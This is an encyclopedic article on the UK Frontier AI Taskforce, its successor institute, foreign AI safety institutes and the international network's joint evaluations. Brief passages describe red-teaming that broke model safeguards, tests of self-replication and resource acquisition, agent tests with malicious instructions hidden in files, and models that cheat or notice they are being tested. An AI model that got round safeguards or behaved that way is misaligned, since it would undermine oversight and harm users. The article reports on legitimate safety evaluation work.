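# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and its influence on government AI safety institutes

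## What the taskforce was and what others could copy

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a UK government unit set up in 2023 to assess the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced it in April of that year with an initial £100 million. On 2 November they turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, brought machine learning researchers onto the government's staff and had no regulatory powers. Other governments have since set up AI safety institutes, public bodies whose technical staff study and test advanced AI systems, usually without regulatory powers. Judging how much the taskforce influenced them requires first identifying what they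 could have copied.

### From national capability to safety

The taskforce began as industrial policy. In a March 2023 update of its foreign and security strategy, the UK government promised a task force of government and industry experts to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Foundation models are AI systems, trained on huge volumes of text, images or other data, that can do many different tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT are the best-known kind.

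On 24 April the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced funding for the promised unit and gave it its first name, the Foundation Model Taskforce. Most of the press release concerned economic growth and better public services. Ministers earmarked the money for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" and expected the first public-service pilots within six months. The press release presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public, although ministers also wanted the taskforce to act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety".

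The priorities shifted in June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey, since 2018. The UK government's announcement of 18 June, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, described safety research as a key focus for the months before the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November (the Bletchley summit). The unit was renamed on 7 September. In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave the risks of frontier systems as the reason for the new name. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, still listed the older aims of strengthening national AI capability and delivering uses of AI in the public sector,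 alongside safety research.

The taskforce kept its new name only briefly. The prime minister announced a permanent institute on 26 October, and the taskforce became that institute a week later, on the last day of the Bletchley summit. By then Hogarth had chaired the taskforce for less than twenty weeks.

It is safer to treat the £100 million as the starting budget of a unit with several jobs than as the amount Britain spent on safety research in 2023. The government first set the money aside for infrastructure and procurement, and neither of the taskforce's two progress reports breaks down its spending. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, later presented the sum as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

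### Frontier AI and safety evaluations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it today. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK institute, acknowledges that the term is contested and also includes narrow systems, built for one task, that could do serious harm. The change from "foundation model" to "frontier" still narrowed the taskforce's subject considerably. Thousands of foundation models exist, most of them weak, and the taskforce wanted to study the few with abilities that no machine had shown before.

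A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, with a focus on risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four ways of running one. In an automated assessment, testers put large sets of questions to a model and score the answers, which is quick but shallow. In red-teaming, human experts spend long sessions probing the model for dangerous abilities and trying to break its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people attempting a harmful task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as web search. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, likens this method to a randomised controlled trial. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a goal to pursue with little human input.

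Two studies from the months before the Bletchley summit show how much the choice of method matters. Government researchers tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. This measured the models' knowledge, but not whether a novice using one could do anything dangerous in a laboratory. Experts from the security firm Trail of Bits split a cyberattack into discrete tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. They concluded that the models might help novices with a limited number of tasks, but they could not measure this uplift directly because they had no comparison group of novices working without a model.

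An evaluation does not clear a model for release. DSIT defined evaluations as systematic assessments that are not a "pass/fail test", and warned that they may miss the limits of a system's capabilities. A government that copied this practice would get information about models, but would still have to decide separately what to do with it.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers said from the first press release that they had modelled the new unit on the Vaccine Taskforce. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the business department hosted that body from April 2020 to September 2022 to secure COVID-19 vaccines for the population, provide for their distribution abroad and build up production at home. Its outside chair, Kate Bingham, a well-known figure in the life sciences, reported directly to the prime minister (Pharmacy Business, *UK appoints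 Kate Bingham as chair of its Covid-19 vaccine taskforce*).

The Vaccines Task Force appealed as a model because it was fast. In *Key features of the Vaccines Task Force*, a short personal note, Vallance (2021), then the government's chief scientific adviser, attributed its success to experts brought in quickly from outside, an existing department that could handle their IT and contracts, and one accountable person who answered to the prime minister and could make decisions with very few committees. He also stressed being willing to invest in projects that might all fail, planning procurement from the start, and having a "very clear and measurable outcome objective". When ministers appointed Hogarth, they promised his unit the same "agility and delegated authority".

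The AI taskforce adopted the Vaccine Taskforce's staffing and reporting lines more fully than its powers. It had the outside chair, the outside experts and the host department, but no measure of success as clear as a count of vaccine doses. Its bargaining position was also weaker. Vallance thought that companies had engaged with the Vaccine Taskforce partly because it offered them secure procurement, whereas the AI taskforce wanted to examine companies' most valuable products and was not a major customer for them. The Frontier AI Taskforce described itself as "a start-up inside government", but its spending went through the same Treasury controls as the rest of DSIT's. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, a 2026 commentary by Coleman and Lawrence, counts a ring-fenced budget, fast-tracked ministerial approval and powers across several departments among the main reasons for the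 vaccine unit's success.

Their commentary concerns a different body with a similar name, the "AI Taskforce" that Andy Burnham's government created in July 2026, again on the vaccine model and with Vallance as chair. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes this taskforce's remit as overall AI strategy, growth and the use of AI in public services. The UK institute continues separately, and responsibility for it is moving to the prime minister's office.

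### The parts of the design

Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister, which gave the taskforce political weight, and to the technology secretary, which tied it to a department with staff, contracts and a budget. The rest of the structure was conventional. DSIT's most senior official was accountable for the taskforce's spending, its ministers answered to Parliament, and Ollie Ilott, a career civil servant from the prime minister's private office, ran the unit as director. As an outside chair, Hogarth also had a conflict of interest that a career official probably would not have had. He was an investor in the industry he was about to examine, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

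In its second progress report, of 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named recruitment as its hardest problem and wrote: "We can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Sunak had argued that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not rely on firms "marking their own homework". To check the companies' claims, the state needed researchers who could have worked for them. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor, joined as research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger came from Cambridge to help plan the research. Jade Leung left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The taskforce also tried to offer working conditions closer to those in industry, including computing power through the prime minister's data science team and, later, a new national supercomputer in Bristol.

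The advisory board brought together AI researchers and national security officials, who seldom work together. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a specialist in making AI systems act as their designers intend, served with the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor, represented everyday uses of AI. The security officials were included because of the nature of the tests. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) argued that only governments can evaluate risks to national security, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge and could expose private testers to legal trouble. The board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley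 summit. His dual role helped both the taskforce and the summit at the time, but it now makes their influence on other countries harder to tell apart.

Outside contracts let the taskforce begin work before it had a full team. ARC Evals, a non-profit (now METR), had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Trail of Bits supplied cybersecurity expertise. In October, SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) reported further contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty to study how far AI raises people's abilities in specialised fields and how well current safeguards hold. In Faculty's work, simple prompting broke the safeguards at once, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Contracting out is probably the easiest feature for a government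 with few specialists to copy, though it depends on a supply of capable testing firms, most of which were American or British.

The taskforce also had no legal right to inspect models and relied on a promise of early access from the leading companies. Sunak defended the absence of regulation by arguing that the government should favour innovation by default, and that it could not write sensible laws for a technology it did not yet understand. The UK institute's founding paper states that the new body "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for companies' decisions to release models. This design needs no legislation, which helps explain how the government could set up the unit so quickly and why other countries might find it attractive. However, it lets companies refuse access, which would be a bigger problem for a small country with little to offer developers than it was for Britain.

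### The hiring figures

The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join and had three years' experience. After 11 weeks the team's total had passed 50 years, and by 30 October, seven weeks later, it had reached 150. By then the taskforce also had 11 partner organisations.

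The fiftyfold increase was measured from a single person near the beginning of a career, so the absolute numbers are more informative. The team added about four years of experience a week up to September and about 14 a week in the run-up to the Bletchley summit. Growth then slowed sharply. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the third progress report, gives a total of 168 years of experience and a technical staff of 23 in January 2024. By then Krueger had gone back to academia. The second report had announced the recruitment of Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, but by January she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together.

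Hogarth called this total "our core KPI", or key performance indicator. It measures hiring, so a team could double it without running any tests. Neither of the 2023 reports explains how to count someone who kept a university post. The figures are strong evidence that a government can attract such people quickly on public-sector pay, but they do not show what the team found out. The taskforce's most public piece of research, a set of ten-minute demonstrations at the Bletchley summit, does not show this either, since the AI Safety Institute later wrote that their purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research".

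### What passed to the institute

The conversion in November split the taskforce's mission. The UK institute took over safety research and evaluations, along with the research team, the chair and the advisory board. The other two jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability, stayed in DSIT as policy work, as Markson (2023) reported the next day in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Those two aims had dominated the announcement in April. A foreign official who looked to London for a model after November 2023 would have seen a specialised safety body without the industrial policy it began with.

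The UK institute also gained things that the taskforce never had. The government promised to fund it every year until the end of the decade at the taskforce's 2024–25 level, provided that it could show a continuing need for the money. The government also gave it a formal role in sharing information between companies, governments and researchers, and made it the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety agreed at the Bletchley summit. The institute also began pre-deployment testing, in which a developer lets outsiders examine a model before its public release. Hogarth announced the start of this testing in February 2024, three months after the taskforce ended.

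## How far other governments followed the model

Within a year of the taskforce's conversion, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something close to one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) makes the strongest claim of British influence. It says that people typically attribute the model to the UK, and it begins the model's history with the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" that shares three traits: technical staff working inside government, a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. By September 2023 the taskforce largely fitted this description too, although it still officially had industrial aims.

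They credit the influence on all three institutes to "the process in the UK that culminated with the Bletchley summit", of which the taskforce was only one part. They treat the question of why the institutes arose as beyond the scope of their brief. The traits the three institutes share cannot prove copying, because they grouped the institutes for being alike. Other writers give the summit most of the credit. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, use the term "Bletchley effect" for the spread of institutes after November 2023. Marta Granados Hernández, in a 2026 article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, describes even the UK institute as having come out of the summit and never mentions the taskforce.

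### What each government built

The table compares the bodies as they stood in 2024. Most of the details come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the think tank CFG. Araujo and colleagues also took most of their figures from that comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Start | Host | Known funding | Regulatory powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Taskforce April 2023, institute November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million at first, then yearly funding to 2030 | None |
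| US | Announced November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $10 million for 2024–25 | None |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | None |
| Singapore | Centre June 2022, new role May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million from October 2022 | None |
| EU | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million for setting up | Enforces the AI Act |
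| France | July 2024 | Two national research and testing bodies | Unclear | None |

The budgets are not quite comparable, because the British figure was a starting sum and the American one covers a single year. The US institute's funding was also less secure, since it depended on what Congress gave its parent agency each year.

### The United States

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the American institute at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak had announced the British one and a day before he launched it. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quotes a British official as saying that the Americans had told London of their plan months earlier, and that both sides had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit.

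If the official was right, the taskforce was the only British body American planners could have had in mind, since the summit had not yet taken place and the UK institute did not exist. But an early American plan is just as consistent with the US having come up with the idea on its own. The official also had a reason to give a friendly account, because the timing had annoyed people in Britain. Anand Menon, the director of a London think tank, told Bloomberg that the US had "cut across the summit".

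American officials did not present Britain as their model. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo welcomed the UK institute but cited the priorities of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days earlier, as the reason for creating a US one. She placed the US institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, and promised to build on NIST's long record of scientific definitions and metrics. The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), lists the UK institute as a partner for coordinating work.

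The US institute shared the British interest in testing the most advanced models, and it too relied on companies' consent. Its other tasks, which were typical of NIST, included developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content and running a consortium of outside organisations, which NIST (2023) invited people to join the day after Raimondo's speech. More than 200 organisations had joined by February 2024, when the taskforce's successor was still working mainly through its own researchers and a small set of contractors. The US institute had only about a dozen staff of its own in late 2024.

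### Japan

Japan's founding papers come closest to naming Britain as a model. The Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), which sets out the new institute's plans, says that Japan created the institute on 14 February 2024, just as the US and the UK had created theirs. A background slide on the UK institute explains that it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had been working provisionally under Sunak's direct control. Japanese officials therefore knew where the British institute had come from, but citing it alongside the American one does not show that they took their design from either.

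The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traces its origins to the UK summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on rules for AI that Japan started in May 2023 as chair of the G7. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute in December 2023, the same month the G7 agreed the Hiroshima framework. According to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, he said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Japan needed an organisation to research evaluation methods and create standards. At that stage the government also imagined that the institute would accredit AI companies, which the taskforce never did. The provisional list of duties in the economy ministry's press release, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), does not include accreditation.

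Like the taskforce, the Japanese institute recruited its head from outside government. Akiko Murakami was the chief digital officer of an insurance company and had earlier researched AI at IBM. But the institute's structure looks very different from the British one. Ten ministries and government offices and five public research bodies take part. A council of ministries meets two or three times a year to consider important matters, and a steering committee under Murakami meets monthly. Araujo and colleagues describe first-wave institutes as small bodies free of complicated procedures, which fits the British institute much better than the Japanese one. In its report for 2024, the Japan AI Safety Institute wrote that Britain had combined policy and technical decisions in one body inside a ministry, whereas in Japan the Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy and the institute carried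 out the technical work.

The Japanese institute's early work programme drew more on American work than on British work. The Cabinet Office's first deadlines were to publish a Japanese translation of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by the end of March 2024 and a comparison of that framework with Japan's own guidelines for business by the end of May. A draft procedure for red-teaming was to follow in August. The institute did not plan to do its own research and development, and expected to use evaluations from foreign institutes. Like the British body, it has no legal powers. *AIと規制について* ("On AI and regulation"; Hiramoto, 2024), a talk by its deputy director, began with a note that the institute was not a regulator.

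### Singapore, the EU and later institutes

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to a body older than the UK taskforce. The government launched the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022 to lead national research into technologies that make digital services trustworthy (IMDA, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, 2022). The centre became the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024 (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

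Britain cannot have inspired Singapore's centre, but it may have helped to change its direction. Six months before the redesignation, in a statement for the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, accepted the principle that governments should be able to test frontier systems themselves. She also agreed to build testing tools with the UK. Araujo and colleagues also think that Singapore refocused its centre on the first-wave model, though they could not tell whether it had come to work like a first-wave institute.

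The EU AI Office departs furthest from the British design. EU institutions had been working on a body to govern AI since 2021, and the office enforces the AI Act, a law covering the whole European market. It also has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models. According to CFG, the European Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced an international network of such bodies in May 2024. CFG argues that the office is not really a safety institute, partly because it hired slowly. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist, whereas the "UK AISI" had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. Those 81 days, from June to September 2023, were the taskforce's. Its fast recruitment was among the features that foreign observers most admired, but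 the EU office did not match it.

The other cases are looser still:

- Canada set aside C$50 million over five years in its April 2024 budget. Araujo and colleagues thought its plans resembled the first wave, but had few details to judge by.
- South Korea made its plan official at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which it hosted jointly with the UK. Yoo, Noh and colleagues, at a South Korean software policy institute, present this as a step after the British, American and Japanese foundations.
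- France divided its AI Evaluation Center between Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, a testing laboratory. The centre combines evaluations with a stronger interest in innovation.
- India was consulting the public about an institute in October 2024, as Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, reported. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had argued in June that one would keep India involved in international talks and might help to fend off burdensome regulation.
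- Australia joined the network agreement in May 2024 without announcing much about its plans.

By September 2026, the countries with institutes included South Korea, India, Australia and Kenya, according to Wählisch (2026) in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. Germany was about to join them. In November 2023 its government had noted the founding of the UK institute with interest and said it looked forward to exploring cooperation. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute. The subject had drawn public attention through a debate over whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against Germany's financial system.

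The German institute will study the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work on common standards with foreign partners, much as the British one does. The rest of its design is undecided, and four cities want to host it. Bitkom, the digital industry association, favours a narrow research mandate focused on threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. Any British influence probably comes almost entirely from the British institute, which has nearly three years of testing experience and a current name similar to the German one's, rather than from the taskforce.

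### Agreements, people and software

The order of events is consistent with British influence in most of these cases, but it provides little evidence of how that influence worked. Bilateral agreements are one possible route, though most came too late to explain why an institute exists. Raimondo and Donelan signed the memorandum between the American and British institutes on 1 April 2024, five months after both governments had announced them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* sets out plans for a common approach to testing, at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, and possible exchanges of staff. The UK institute then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and the American institute received the results. This is evidence that Britain influenced how another institute worked,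 although the taskforce had ended seven months earlier.

Canada's institute is more likely to have been influenced by Britain at its founding, because the two countries agreed a partnership on 20 May 2024, when the institute had little more than a budget. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) provides for secondments, shared priority access to Britain's new computing resources, and a joint research programme. In ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety*, the two countries also promised to share expertise in testing.

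Singapore and Britain announced a memorandum on joint research and testing in November 2024. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) traces this cooperation to a broader agreement on emerging technologies of 27 June 2023. The taskforce already existed by then, but the 2023 agreement only committed the two governments to exploring cooperation on AI.

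Paul Christiano is the most direct personal link between the taskforce and the US institute. He was on the advisory board that the Frontier AI Taskforce announced in September 2023, and in April 2024 Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety at the US institute, to design and run tests of frontier models. His career suggests that he had the relevant expertise before he advised the taskforce. He had already led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center in the US, and launched the testing project that became METR, one of the taskforce's own contractors. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed all of this in the biography it published with his appointment, but omitted the British advisory role. Both governments were recruiting from the same small, largely American field, and Britain started earlier.

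Other governments could adopt British methods through software without copying the British organisation. In 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations, as open-source software that other institutes can use and adapt for free. Granados Hernández counts this openness among the UK institute's strengths, though she does not name a foreign government that uses the tool. Inspect came out after the taskforce had ended, so even wide adoption would be to the credit of the institute rather than the taskforce.

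### Older bodies and a common problem

Another possible explanation is that governments responded independently to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which confronted many of them with the same problem at once, and that each turned to the institutions it already had. NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, three months before ministers announced the taskforce. Singapore had its research centre, the EU had its draft law, and Japan had the chair of the G7. Governments could also learn testing methods without relying on the UK, because safety evaluations took off inside AI companies and a few non-profits in late 2022 and early 2023, according to Araujo and colleagues.

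This explanation accounts well for the differences in host bodies, budgets and powers, but less well for the similarities. Within a few months, several governments chose to have a technical body test advanced models without regulating them, and some gave it the same name, although they could have set up regulators, research programmes or advisory councils. Imitation may have had little to do with the lack of regulatory powers, since a body without them is quicker to set up and offends fewer companies. The name and the focus on frontier models are harder to explain without the British example.

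Rivalry may also have helped institutes spread. CFG thinks governments founded them partly because each country wanted to shape international rules in its own way, and Raimondo told the Bletchley summit that "we will compete as nations". A government could respond to a competitor's institute this way without admiring its design. The British example probably affected when governments acted and what they called their new bodies more than how they organised them. Far fewer governments copied the taskforce's outside chair with a direct line to the prime minister, its fast hiring or its large starting budget.

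### The renamings of 2025

Both original institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. When the UK institute opened, the government promised it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still depended on companies' consent. Granados Hernández reports that in 2026 it was the only body outside the US with access to Claude Mythos to assess the model's safety, and that within a week it published a warning about the model's ability to hack critical infrastructure.

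The American change went further. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST. As Wählisch describes, the new mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Britain had moved the other way in November 2023, when its new institute dropped the taskforce's industrial aims. The American centre continued to evaluate models, and some of its experts stayed. The OpenAI Foundation described Christiano as a senior technical adviser at the centre when he joined the foundation's board in September 2026. But Chris Fall, who became director in April 2026, resigned three months later, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

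## What the international network took from it and what it has done

A year after the taskforce closed, its successor and nine other government bodies formed an international network. The idea goes back to the Bletchley summit, which the taskforce had helped prepare.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

On the summit's second day, world leaders held a session on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, lists eleven parties: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Ten AI companies also took part. According to the UK government, the governments wanted to invest in public testing capacity, share evaluation results where relevant and eventually develop common standards. They also agreed that companies should no longer be solely responsible for determining whether frontier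 models were safe, the argument Sunak had made for the taskforce.

The same eleven parties signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) at the next summit, on 21 May 2024. The statement refers back to the Bletchley testing session and expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The commitments were loose and had no budget or timetable. Cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents, and building evaluations and datasets together.

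Raimondo announced the network at the Seoul summit. Germany and Italy were potential members at that point, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In September, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed a list that left both out and added Kenya. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

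CSIS gives no reason for the change. It may be partly because political leaders signed the statement, whereas the network's members are organisations. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described them as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices" working on safety and evaluation. Germany did not decide to create an institute until 2026, and CFG found in 2024 that neither Germany nor Italy had announced substantial plans. But Australia and Kenya had not clearly committed to an institute either, and Kenya had signed only the broader ministerial statement issued in Seoul a day after the leaders' statement. Germany and Italy were also represented indirectly through the EU, although France was too and still had its own seat.

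The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Kenya among the signatories of that statement. Chile, Indonesia, Nigeria and others also signed but did not join the network, so signing cannot explain Kenya's membership.

The members first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the US as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, they chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and including more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. That total appears to count only the first year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2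 million programme.

### How the members work together

Before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS wrote that the network had no hierarchy and that members decided by consensus or opted in to projects. The UK has coordinated it since December 2025. Members tend to meet alongside large machine learning conferences, as they did in Vancouver and San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in 2026.

In their joint tests, they have mostly shared methods and materials, such as translated questions, computer code, records of models' answers and human judgements of those answers. Two or three institutes have led each exercise. In the multilingual test that Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe, the work went as follows:

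1. Members translated existing English test questions, and native speakers checked the translations.
2. Singapore put the questions to the models using Moonshot, its open-source testing software.
3. Another language model, acting as a judge, scored the answers.
4. Staff at each institute labelled the answers in their own languages, following a guide written in Singapore.
5. Singapore compared the human and automated scores and led the analysis.

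The first two exercises used models with open weights, which anyone could download and run. The institutes therefore did not need the pre-deployment access that had been central to the taskforce's plans.

### The three joint tests

| Date | Models | Subject | Languages | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, academic knowledge | 14, in the knowledge test | US, UK, Singapore |
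| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests, cybersecurity | 10 | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| July 2025 | Anonymised | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity | 9, in the leak and fraud tests | Singapore, UK |

The most useful result of the first exercise was a disagreement between Singapore and the US over Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9% and the US at 96.4%, although both had given it the same eight worked examples (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams compared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how much text the model could produce while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

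On the reading test, the US scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The gap was not due to a mistake. American testers had spent more time improving their instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. A government comparing two models could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in ability.

All ten members had some part in the second exercise. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though they stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In languages including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Human reviewers also found errors in the automated scores, especially in Telugu and Farsi,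 according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The main results came from a single run with few reviewers per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and a French one, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations.

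Every member except the US took part in the third exercise, which tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using 156 tasks per language and simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed by refusing them. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in, for example, a file the agent had to read. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

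These rates were lower than in the earlier conversational tests, but the models and tasks had changed too. The rates also don't separate danger from incompetence, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. The judge models were also unreliable. In *International joint testing exercise*, the UK institute (UK AISI) reports that they disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The judges were usually too lenient, and in one case classed a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless.

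The UK led the cybersecurity part, testing two open models with the EU AI Office and Australia. Raising an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13–40% of the tasks that agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no further joint tests published by the network as of November 2026. The network's three exercises improved testing methods but were not meant to establish whether a particular model was safe to release.

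### The best-practice document

Members turned these lessons into written guidance. In February 2026, after their San Diego meeting, they published eight areas of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages and cultures (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). By July the network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, had completed its first full document, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses.

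Under the guidance, evaluators should first decide why a test is needed and exactly which ability it should measure. They should then look for existing benchmarks that fit, avoiding any that are too easy to distinguish between strong models or that may have been in the models' training data. They should also check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The most specific advice concerns elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. Testers who adjust these on the same questions they use for the final score can inflate the result. NAAIMES recommends exploring with two to five questions, tuning on roughly 70–80% of the total and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final test. It treats these proportions as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions matters more.

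Evaluators should also start with small trial runs, keep complete logs that include the model version and settings, and report the uncertainty in their results. They should read transcripts for signs that a model cheated or recognised that it was being tested. Much of this advice would have helped the three teams in the 2024 pilot.

The document covers only automated tests of capability. It leaves out the UK institute's other three methods (agent evaluations, red-teaming and human uplift studies) and the interpretation of results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Individual institutes have published their own views on unresolved questions: Singapore on testing whole AI systems, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to prioritise when resources are short.

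### The new name and the American role

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's announcement of 9 December, attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and said that members would concentrate on the science of measurement. It did not explain why "safety" was removed. The British and American institutes had both dropped the word earlier that year, which is probably part of the reason. The joint tests had been about measurement from the start, so the new name describes them quite well.

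American participation looked uncertain from the beginning. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, raised concerns about the future of the US institute a week after the San Francisco meeting. But the US stayed in the network. It sent a representative to the 2025 Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian government, and hosted the San Diego meeting, where the UK became coordinator.

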